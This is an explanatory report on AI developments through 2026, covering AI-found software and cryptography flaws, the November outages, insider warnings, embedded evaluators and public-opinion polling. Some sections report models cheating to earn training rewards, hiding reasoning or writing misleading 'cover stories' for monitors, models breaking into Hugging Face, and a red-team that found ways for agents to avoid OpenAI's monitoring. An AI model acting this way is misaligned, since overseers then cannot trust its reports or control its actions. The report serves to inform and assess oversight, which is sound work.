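In October a wave of critical flaws, including one in the software-development platform GitLab, led people to speak of a "Black October". Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher who had called Anthropic "anti-science" in June over the hidden limits, wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that this was when the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance had just paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions, but he cautioned that the industry had a long history of thefts before AI.

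### The November outages

Between 12 and 17 November, several large American systems failed. Microsoft 365 went down for almost a day, the aviation regulator grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours, customers of several banks could not reach their money, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal classified network. A Fortune headline described bank accounts and airline tickets as "under attack from rogue AI".

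No company or agency has called any of the failures an attack. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence whatsoever" that they were connected. Microsoft traced its outage to a bug in an update from July. The transportation secretary blamed the flight groundings on a contractor who was replacing copper wiring with fibre. Neither explanation involves AI, although Microsoft's doesn't include its reason for making the July update.

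AI probably played an indirect part in the bank and NSA failures. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told Forlini that both were linked to botched patches that technicians had been rushing out to fix flaws found by AI. According to McAfee (2026), in *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington*, three anonymous sources told the Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had given members of Congress the same explanation. Publicly, the NSA mentioned only routine maintenance and JPMorgan Chase only a "technical issue".

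If the private account is right, defenders caused the disruption while trying to prevent attacks. Steinhauer compared it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse. The comparison is fair only if attackers would have exploited those flaws, and no one can know how many they would have exploited.

### How close free models have come

The restrictions on Mythos 5 matter less once anyone can download a model that hacks equally well. GLM-5.2 can be downloaded, but it was not yet as good at hacking as Mythos 5. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found the same on short exercises. On the simulated company network that Mythos Preview had taken over in April, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6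 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled.

Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, while it did safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. By October it was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that it scored at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, which was mid-March to mid-April, counting back from the paper's publication on 16 October. GLM-5.3 was therefore probably just short of Mythos Preview, which was released on 7 April and was well above the trend at the time.

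AISI's July estimate of four to seven months came from different tests, so the two figures don't show that the gap has widened.

A practical test was more worrying than the index. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, the fix becomes public before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Starting from a published fix is easier than finding a new flaw. But building exploits was the skill that public models had mostly lacked in April, and less than seven months later a free model had much of it. The result also weakens Thickstun's argument for equal access, because attackers can start work as soon as a fix is public, while users must wait for the update.

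### A verdict on each part of the warning

Anthropic was right about what Mythos Preview could do. Critics who called the warning marketing had a point about the company's incentives, but rivals soon built models with similar capabilities, and software makers are still working through the flaws that such models find.

The prediction of misuse is credible but only partly tested. Attackers were already using weaker models, and someone apparently found a way around Anthropic's safeguards within days of the June launch. But nobody seems to have shown that a major attack depended on Mythos Preview or its successors. Possible reasons include restricted access and the difficulty of tracing an exploit to a model.

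The claim about added harm remains unproven and was too vague to refute. More flaws are public and attackers use them sooner, but there is no good estimate of how much damage this has added. The clearest disruption linked to AI-found flaws so far came from hurried repairs, a risk Anthropic had not warned about.

The case for holding the model back to gain time has held up fairly well. Anthropic used the two months to build its classifiers, while Mozilla and other software makers repaired real flaws. Two months was probably too short, judging by the thousands of bank staff assigned to patching and the November failures. Cheng and colleagues forecast in May that equally capable models could become widely available at any time from late November.

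## Autumn 2026: Warnings about models and findings that outsiders cannot see

Outsiders could not use Claude Mythos Preview in April, but over the next few months they could check much of what Anthropic had claimed about it. From September 2026, people at the leading AI companies also warned about things the public might never examine, including models that only staff could use and a mathematical discovery that nobody would describe.

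### Coxon's resignation and the calls for a slowdown

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human.) His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026).

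Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under so much competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He wrote that researchers saw the hazards and carried on because they believed a rival would move faster if they stopped.

Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and he gave up his Anthropic equity to make it. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he left two months before any of it would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had less financial reason than most insiders to promote the industry.

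He gave more evidence that he was sincere than that the danger was real. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would have to later.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, a personal estimate that nobody can check. He also wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". That admission deserves more weight than the percentage, because he is well placed to know this and it does little to help his employer's reputation.

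Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and three other chief executives, Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, backed him. In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed laws that would require outside testing, put evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain.

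Axios' *Behind the Curtain* suggests why insiders and the public react differently to these warnings. Staff at the big AI companies use new models weeks before anyone else and see early training results months ahead, while an average manager mostly uses AI as a search engine and to write better emails. A warning that seems obvious to insiders can therefore sound like advertising to everyone else, especially when it comes from a company spending billions to develop AI faster.

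Some politicians took the warnings seriously anyway. Within two days of Coxon's resignation, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses the need to beat China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". He was reacting to what insiders believed, because Coxon and Hubinger had not published any new test results.

### Models that staff think nobody should release

On 24 November Axios published a more detailed report, *Scoop: Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026), which cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased ones could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future models inside the companies, while others wanted to stop training new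 ones.

The sources described two technical problems. First, developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and a more capable model is better at cheating to earn the reward. Second, developers have relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a misleading "cover story" for whoever was monitoring them.

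Outsiders can check part of this report. In November an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Anyone with enough computing power can run the program that checks the proof, without access to the model that helped write it. This is good evidence that unreleased models are very capable. It is harder to judge whether they deceive their monitors, because the evidence for that is in internal records that outsiders can't read.

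The number of sources is also hard to interpret. Two dozen is a lot for one news story, but these companies employ thousands of people, and "many employees" could mean a small minority or most of the safety staff.

Most earlier warnings, including OpenAI's in 2019 and Anthropic's in April, were mainly about people misusing a model, and withholding it from them could help. Mills's sources worried instead that nobody could control the models, and a company can lose control of a model it never releases. For example, OpenAI was still testing one of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July.

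Anthropic made the same point in its reply to Mills. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson said, adding that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It had already delayed training one recent model to improve security. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In the replies as Mills reported them, neither company disputed that staff had these fears.

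Within hours, Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models ‘too dangerous to release’* (2026) retold the Axios report with the 2019 wording in quotation marks. This time the wording was close to what the sources had said, though they were anonymous employees and not the companies.

### A discovery about encryption that nobody would describe

Banks, websites and messaging apps protect data with mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. RSA, a method from 1977, relies on the difficulty of working out which two large prime numbers someone has multiplied together. Many newer systems use a problem based on elliptic curves instead. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, but nobody has built one. The US standards agency, NIST, has already chosen replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, that should withstand such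 a machine.

Since October, people online had claimed that AI companies were hiding a way to break RSA. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) traces how the rumour spread after the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he trusted what he had heard, though he had not seen the work. Two days later he added that the breakthrough he knew about posed no imminent danger to any encryption in use. Twenty-one cryptographers formed a group on 29 November to advise on how to disclose such discoveries.

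The next day Anthropic published an AI-assisted theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. It had already shown the result to the new group and the US government. Because the papers were public, specialists could assess them at once. Yael Tauman Kalai, a cryptographer at MIT, said the work would not threaten today's encryption (Constantin, 2026, *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*).

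Most of the alarm came from separate findings that nobody published. On 2 December the NSA told operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the agency's explanation that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The NSA wrote that these discoveries, together with quantum computing, presented "a significant threat".

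In a joint statement about the discoveries the same day, the NSA and two other US agencies described no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

Both can be true. The NSA was mainly addressing people who protect military and intelligence secrets, some of which must stay secret for decades. It warned that adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. An attack that becomes practical in ten years is a serious problem if it reveals a spy's identity, but not if it reveals an old grocery order. The timing may also partly reflect a 1 January deadline in the agency's existing rules, which Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

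On 3 December Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that there had been a discovery. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Whitehouse said it concerned algorithms in current use, which he would not name, and was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice papers. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

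The British agency's evidence is better than the companies' word because the agency has no product to sell. But the evidence is not fully independent, because the agency learned of the discovery from the US through classified channels.

### What the companies disclosed on 5 December

Three days after the NSA's notice, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they wrote that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, were unrelated to the lattice papers and were not "an immediate threat to the public".

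The companies did not name the algorithms or say how much weaker they now were. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had consulted the government on what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings, and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

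The companies' own plans were the most informative part of the statement. Both had expected to take several more years to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography, but now aimed to finish in the first half of 2027. Changing encryption across a large company is expensive and can break things, so the earlier date suggests that they believe their own warning. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that an executive order from June gives US agencies until 2035 to complete the change, with earlier deadlines for important systems. Britain wants its highest-priority systems moved by the end of 2030.

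The statement also served the companies' interests. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, notes that the companies argued against restricting cryptography research by American AI companies. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies' experience supports her, because if two companies can find such weaknesses separately within a few months, a third probably can too.

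Keeping a mathematical weakness in encryption secret can achieve only so much. A software maker can fix a browser flaw with an update, but nobody can repair a weakness in mathematics, so users have to replace the algorithm everywhere, which takes years. The replacement protects only later messages, and anyone who recorded earlier ones can read them once they get hold of the attack.

### Guessing the algorithm

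Outsiders soon tried to work out what was wrong. The NSA had told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, some of them common on websites and in cryptocurrencies. It did not describe these as broken, and none had been approved for its most sensitive networks. But it accepted a strong version of RSA as a stopgap. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from this guidance that the problem was probably an attack that works on ordinary computers against widely used 256-bit elliptic curves.

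The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the research had not broken RSA-2048, the version of RSA used in online finance (summarised in bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*, 2026). *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) says Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that the elliptic curve P-256 was "broken". Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed. He advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.

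The case for elliptic curves is plausible but weaker than it looks from the number of reports. Valsorda drew an inference from an official notice, Schneier repeated something he had heard, and Prince may have deliberately kept his advice broad.

Even if Schneier's source is right, "broken" could mean several things. Cryptographers call an algorithm broken when someone finds an attack faster than the algorithm was designed to allow. The best publicly known attack on a curve like P-256 takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. If a new attack took 2<sup>100</sup> steps, it would be about 270 million times faster, and specialists would rightly abandon the curve. But a machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to recover one key. If the new attack took 2<sup>60</sup> steps, the same machine would need about a second. The companies' statement fits the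 first case much better than the second, though readers can't tell from it how much the attack could still be improved.

Some experts urged calm. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, called the matter a strategic priority and not a tactical emergency. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

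Investors also had to guess. The price of Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves to prove that an owner authorised a payment, fell sharply, while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. Tsai records that within hours of the NSA's notice, 50 bitcoins moved from each of four wallets, untouched since Bitcoin's first year, to addresses with better protection. On 5 December Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 but lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

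By then the government was trying to reassure people. In *The world is not ending*, a US official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food."

Soghoian, a specialist in privacy and security, thinks this kind of panic is itself harmful. He fears that people will rush to replace encryption without the years of planning that preceded the year 2000. Hurried patches apparently caused some of November's outages, which supports his concern. As he understands it, the experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret, so everyone else has to rely on people who know less or can't speak freely.

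### Proving later what you knew

A company can make a secret claim partly checkable without revealing the secret. The simplest way is a hash commitment. A hash function is a public procedure that turns any document, however long, into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters. For the word "hello" they start with 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" they start with 185f8db3, so even a tiny change to the document produces an unrelated result. A commitment works like this:

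1. The company writes down its finding in full, including which algorithm is weak and how the attack works.
2. It adds a long random number to the document. Otherwise outsiders could guess the contents of a short one. If the document contained only the sentence "P-256 is broken", anyone could compute the fingerprint of that sentence and see that it matched.
3. It computes the fingerprint and publishes it somewhere with a reliable date.
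4. When secrecy is no longer needed, it publishes the document, including the random number.
5. Anyone can then compute the fingerprint again. If it matches, the company has not changed the document since the date in step 3.

To cheat, the company would need two different documents with the same fingerprint. Finding such a pair for SHA-256 would take about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, or more than 10 trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second. (This assumes that nobody finds a weakness in the hash function itself. December's rumours concerned elliptic curves, not hash functions.)

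Anthropic used this method in April for many of the unpatched flaws that Mythos Preview had found. It protects readers against a company that later exaggerates what it knew at the time.

The fingerprint doesn't show that the document is true. In April, a fingerprint could have belonged to a report of a serious flaw or a false alarm, or to an unrelated document. A company could also commit to many predictions and later reveal only those that came true. To avoid suspicion of this, it can announce how many documents it has committed to and promise to reveal all of them by a fixed date.

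The December joint statement included no fingerprint. A fingerprint from each company would have revealed nothing about the attack, but would have let people check years later whether the weaknesses were as modest as the companies implied and whether both companies had found the same thing.

Cryptography also allows a stronger proof. An outsider could create an encryption key that nobody knows how to break, and the company could break it without revealing its method. America 2.0 would treat a repeatable demonstration on a non-trivial RSA key as credible evidence. But a demonstration would reveal to attackers which algorithm to study, and the company could not give one if the attack were still too slow to carry out.

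### Evaluators inside the companies

The other way to check a claim based on secret evidence is to show the evidence to someone outsiders trust. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in April, but testing a finished model reveals little about how a company trains and uses its models. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside the companies.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. It compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

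The comparison with banks is only partly right. Bank examiners have legal authority, whereas METR's staff work at Anthropic because the company agreed to it. But METR can publish its findings, while US examiners' reports on individual banks are normally confidential.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Four organisations are harder to win over than one, and they can disagree with each other in public. But a problem outside all four scopes might go unnoticed, and a delay could matter a great deal if the finding concerned a model about to go on sale.

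In an earlier test, such access uncovered gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes how two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks looking for holes in the monitoring system. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and that OpenAI had not been monitoring models during reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a model earns rewards. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all such training of its most capable models. No outsider could have found these gaps by using ChatGPT, and they are directly relevant to the fears that Mills reported.

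In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks. It found that they were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers speed up too.

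That reason is plausible, and the redactions did not stop METR from reporting that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Readers therefore have good reason to think that METR reached its own conclusion. They still can't judge whether the evidence supports it, because even a short redaction can remove the details a sceptic would want to read.

This mattered within a week, when Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR had just reported that a large acceleration had already happened. The two statements may be compatible, because the policy might define acceleration differently from METR, but most of the evidence that would help readers compare them is redacted.

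Anthropic could at least publish a fingerprint of the full report. METR could confirm that it matched the version its staff had written, and readers could use it to check the missing passages once those were too old to help a competitor and could be released.

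## 2018 to 2026: What surveys show about trust in AI companies and their warnings

Few people will read an evaluator's report or check a cryptographic fingerprint, so when a company says a model is too dangerous to release, most can only go by how much they trust the company. American pollsters have asked about that trust since before GPT-2, and more recently they have also asked about the dangers.

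### Before GPT-2 and during its release

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reported a survey of 2,000 American adults from June 2018, eight months before OpenAI announced GPT-2. Each person rated a few randomly chosen institutions. Of those asked about technology companies, 44% had "a great deal" or "a fair amount" of confidence in them to develop AI, and 41% had that much confidence in them to manage it in the public interest. About half had that much confidence in university researchers and the US military to develop AI. Only 26% trusted the federal government to manage it.

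These figures slightly overstate trust in the companies, because people rated each big company named in the survey lower than "tech companies" in general. Facebook came last, with more than four in ten people having no confidence in it at all. The survey took place shortly after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data.

In 2018, Americans' confidence in these institutions, including the companies, did not predict whether they supported developing AI. By contrast, earlier studies of genetically modified food had found that people who distrusted the industry tended to oppose the product.

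A separate survey of AI researchers ran from 16 September to 13 October 2019, when OpenAI had released three sizes of GPT-2 but was still withholding the largest. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues wrote to 3,030 people who had had papers accepted at two leading conferences, and 524 replied. Of these, 59% supported reviewing work before publication if it had "some chance of adverse impact". Most (84%) thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% thought they must always share the trained model.

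OpenAI described its method but withheld GPT-2, which only about a fifth of these researchers opposed in principle. The specialists who were angry in February 2019 may therefore have been less typical of their field than they seemed. But the questions were about research in general, and a researcher could accept withholding some models and still think it was silly to withhold GPT-2. Only 17% of those contacted replied, and researchers who care about ethics were probably more likely to respond.

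OpenAI was also among the more trusted companies in this survey, along with DeepMind, Google and Microsoft. The warning had evidently not ruined its reputation among researchers within seven months, although there is no earlier survey to show whether that reputation had declined.

Researchers and the public trusted different institutions. On a trust scale from 0 to 3, researchers working in the US gave the American military 0.73, while the public gave it 1.56. Researchers gave the United Nations 1.74, and the public gave it 1.06. A warning endorsed by an institution that one group trusts may therefore do little to convince the other.

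### The same questions, asked again

Three American survey series track changes in opinion into 2026 by repeating the same questions. The Pew Research Center asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Quinnipiac University Poll has asked in three telephone surveys, starting with *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Gallup and Bentley University's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers harm to society and trust in businesses to use AI responsibly.

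| Poll | Answer | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Pew | More concerned than excited | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 50% (2025) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| Gallup | Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" | 31% (2025), 27% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |

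Almost all of the increase in concern that Pew measured came between December 2022 and August 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In May 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies also signed a public statement that AI might cause human extinction, and Pew's figures don't show how much of the increase came from each. Concern then barely changed for two years. Daily Kos' *Where do people fit into an AI future* (2025) reports that the share of people who were more excited than concerned had nearly halved since 2021, from 18%. By August 2026 more than half of Americans were mainly concerned, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026).

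In Gallup's surveys, Americans were about as gloomy about AI in 2023 as in 2026, and more hopeful in between. Trust in businesses fell four points in 2026 but is still higher than it was in 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, it fell from 30% to 20%, and 41% of them now have no trust at all. Gallup asks about businesses in general, including any bank or shop that uses a chatbot, rather than specifically about the few companies that build the models.

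Gallup and Quinnipiac offered different answer choices, which may be why they seem to disagree about how many people expect AI to do more harm than good. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of both, and 52% did. Quinnipiac reported no such option, so many people who would have chosen it probably had to choose between more harm and more good.

The rise in Quinnipiac's series from 44% to 55% is too large to be chance. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the March release, is based on responses from 1,397 adults and has a margin of error of 3.3 points. The later drop from 55% to 53% is well within that margin.

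In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was moving too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

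### Believing in the danger without trusting the company

Politico polled more than 2,000 American adults in September 2026, the month a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning and Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. In the poll, 63% saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026; Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026). That includes the 17% of respondents who were "almost certain" it could. Another 22% put the risk at very small or none.

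In the same poll, 26% thought that AI leaders were issuing such warnings as a marketing stunt. Landymore's conclusion that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying" is stronger than the figures support. The other 74% must include people with no opinion, and people can fear AI without getting the idea from chief executives. For example, a truck driver in Minnesota mentioned *The Terminator* when talking to the Associated Press about AI.

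"Moderate" is also a vague word, and someone who puts the chance of humanity ending at 5% might well call it moderate. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a stricter question, put to 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Only 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, so at least three-quarters of those who thought extinction likely were more concerned about other things. They may not quite mean it, or they may see no point in voting on it.

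Far fewer people trust the companies than believe AI is dangerous. In the largest survey on the subject, Anthropic (2026) had YouGov question 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. The federal government got 20% and independent experts got 43%. Anthropic was campaigning for compulsory independent testing when it published these results, so it has an interest in them, but it is unlikely to have invented a finding that so few people trust its industry.

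This 15% can't be compared directly with the 41% of 2018 because the questions were too different. A person can have a fair amount of confidence in a company to manage AI without trusting it to make the decisions. Trust has probably fallen since 2018, but these two surveys can't show by how much.

The Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey is the best evidence that the same people fear AI and distrust the companies building it, because it asked about both. It found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, which is roughly what the companies warn about, and that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Those shares add up to 147%, so at least 47% of respondents must have given both answers.

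People can believe a company's warning about a danger and trust the company less for creating it. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) found people reasoning this way. The firm recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults in March and April, and read them Elon Musk's statement that AI is more dangerous than nuclear warheads. The warning made an impression on many of them, but a majority did not trust Musk to manage the risk, and several pointed out unprompted that he was building the thing he warned about. Musk is unusually divisive, so the result may not apply to other executives.

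More than three quarters of Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust Dario Amodei to act responsibly with AI, according to a CNBC and Generation Lab survey that The News International reported in August. About 70% said the same of Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg. Four months after withholding Mythos Preview, Amodei was no more trusted than rivals who had criticised that decision or never faced it. Some respondents may not have known who he was. Most people who spoke to Slingshot Strategies knew too little about the AI companies to tell them apart.

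The public's fears also differ from the insiders'. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Anthropic's respondents likewise worried more often about crime, surveillance and terrorism than about AI going rogue. Still, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that models will act on their own to harm people, and that they want to slow AI development rather than stop it.

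It isn't clear whether knowing more about AI makes people more afraid. In Quinnipiac's March survey, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But Anthropic found that people who used AI every day at work and at home worried less than the public about every harm on its list. Such people already tend to like new technology, and people who say they know a lot about AI don't necessarily use it.

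### Two rounds of focus groups

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tried to find out what convinces people of their views on AI, which polls seldom show. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about each passage of a script as they hear it.

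The script argued for regulating AI. It began with present problems, such as lost jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to possible catastrophes, and ended with six policies. These included government testing of AI systems, a duty to report incidents and an emergency "kill switch".

In the July script, the reason given for worrying about catastrophes was that Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had issued warnings. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Both groups supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

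Before the August round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a plain account of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, the danger they had treated as conjecture in July now seemed real to both conservatives and liberals. Participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*.

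Conservatives then grudgingly accepted regulation, but they preferred specific measures to the general idea of "more regulation". Some of the men worried that China would not restrain itself, and most of those favoured a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that officials could enforce them. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. Participants responded badly to a rival script full of promises about health, food and the economy.

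The result is interesting, but the method is weak. Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor any dial scores, so readers cannot check its claim that the effect was "sizable". It also changed more than one thing between the rounds. In the August script, it added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the complaint that AI makes people dumber with the more popular one that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have helped, as could three more weeks of news or a different group of participants.

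Engagious also aimed to find persuasive language. The memo names no sponsor, but it presents "a compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails" as its most important finding, which is what a client campaigning for regulation would want to hear. Engagious had little reason to look for weaknesses in the script it found most persuasive.

Even so, the central finding is plausible. To believe an executive's warning, people have to accept the speaker's judgement about the future, and conservatives apparently had little regard for these speakers. The Hugging Face break-in had already happened, and the victim had reported it before OpenAI admitted responsibility, so people didn't have to take one company's word for it. If this is right, warnings backed by events people can check should persuade some people who aren't persuaded by a speaker's authority. A randomized experiment could test this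 by giving each script to half of a large sample, with everything else the same.

### Nobody seems to have asked about withholding

No published poll or experiment seems to have measured what people think when a company announces a model and refuses to release it, either in general or for GPT-2, Voice Engine, Sora or Mythos Preview. The evidence on how the public regards withheld releases is therefore all indirect.

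The nearest survey question concerns Anthropic's refusal in early 2026 to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, reports a poll of 1,976 adults on 25 February. Most thought that companies should be able to set such limits, and only 29% thought they must give the military full access. In the same poll, 47% considered penalising Anthropic government overreach, while 29% considered it necessary for national security. Slingshot Strategies also heard praise for Anthropic's refusal from supporters of both parties.

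So Americans can approve when an AI company refuses a customer, but in that case the company refused a powerful buyer over uses that many people dislike. When a company withholds a model from the public, poll respondents are among the people who can't use it.

*AI Toplines* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, suggests that many voters would rather AI companies didn't make release decisions. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, just after Anthropic had released Fable 5. Of these, 65% wanted the law to require government review of the most advanced models before release, while 22% preferred a voluntary system. Asked who should set safety standards, 62% chose the government and 24% the companies.

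In the same poll, support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative offered. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% wanted to ban more powerful AI until research had shown it to be safe. When the alternative was compulsory safety measures, support for the ban fell to 21%.

In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments with about 10,800 participants in the US and Britain. Headlines about catastrophic risks from AI made people more concerned about those risks, without making them less concerned about present harms. The experiments did not test whether a warning has a different effect when the company giving it also withholds its product.

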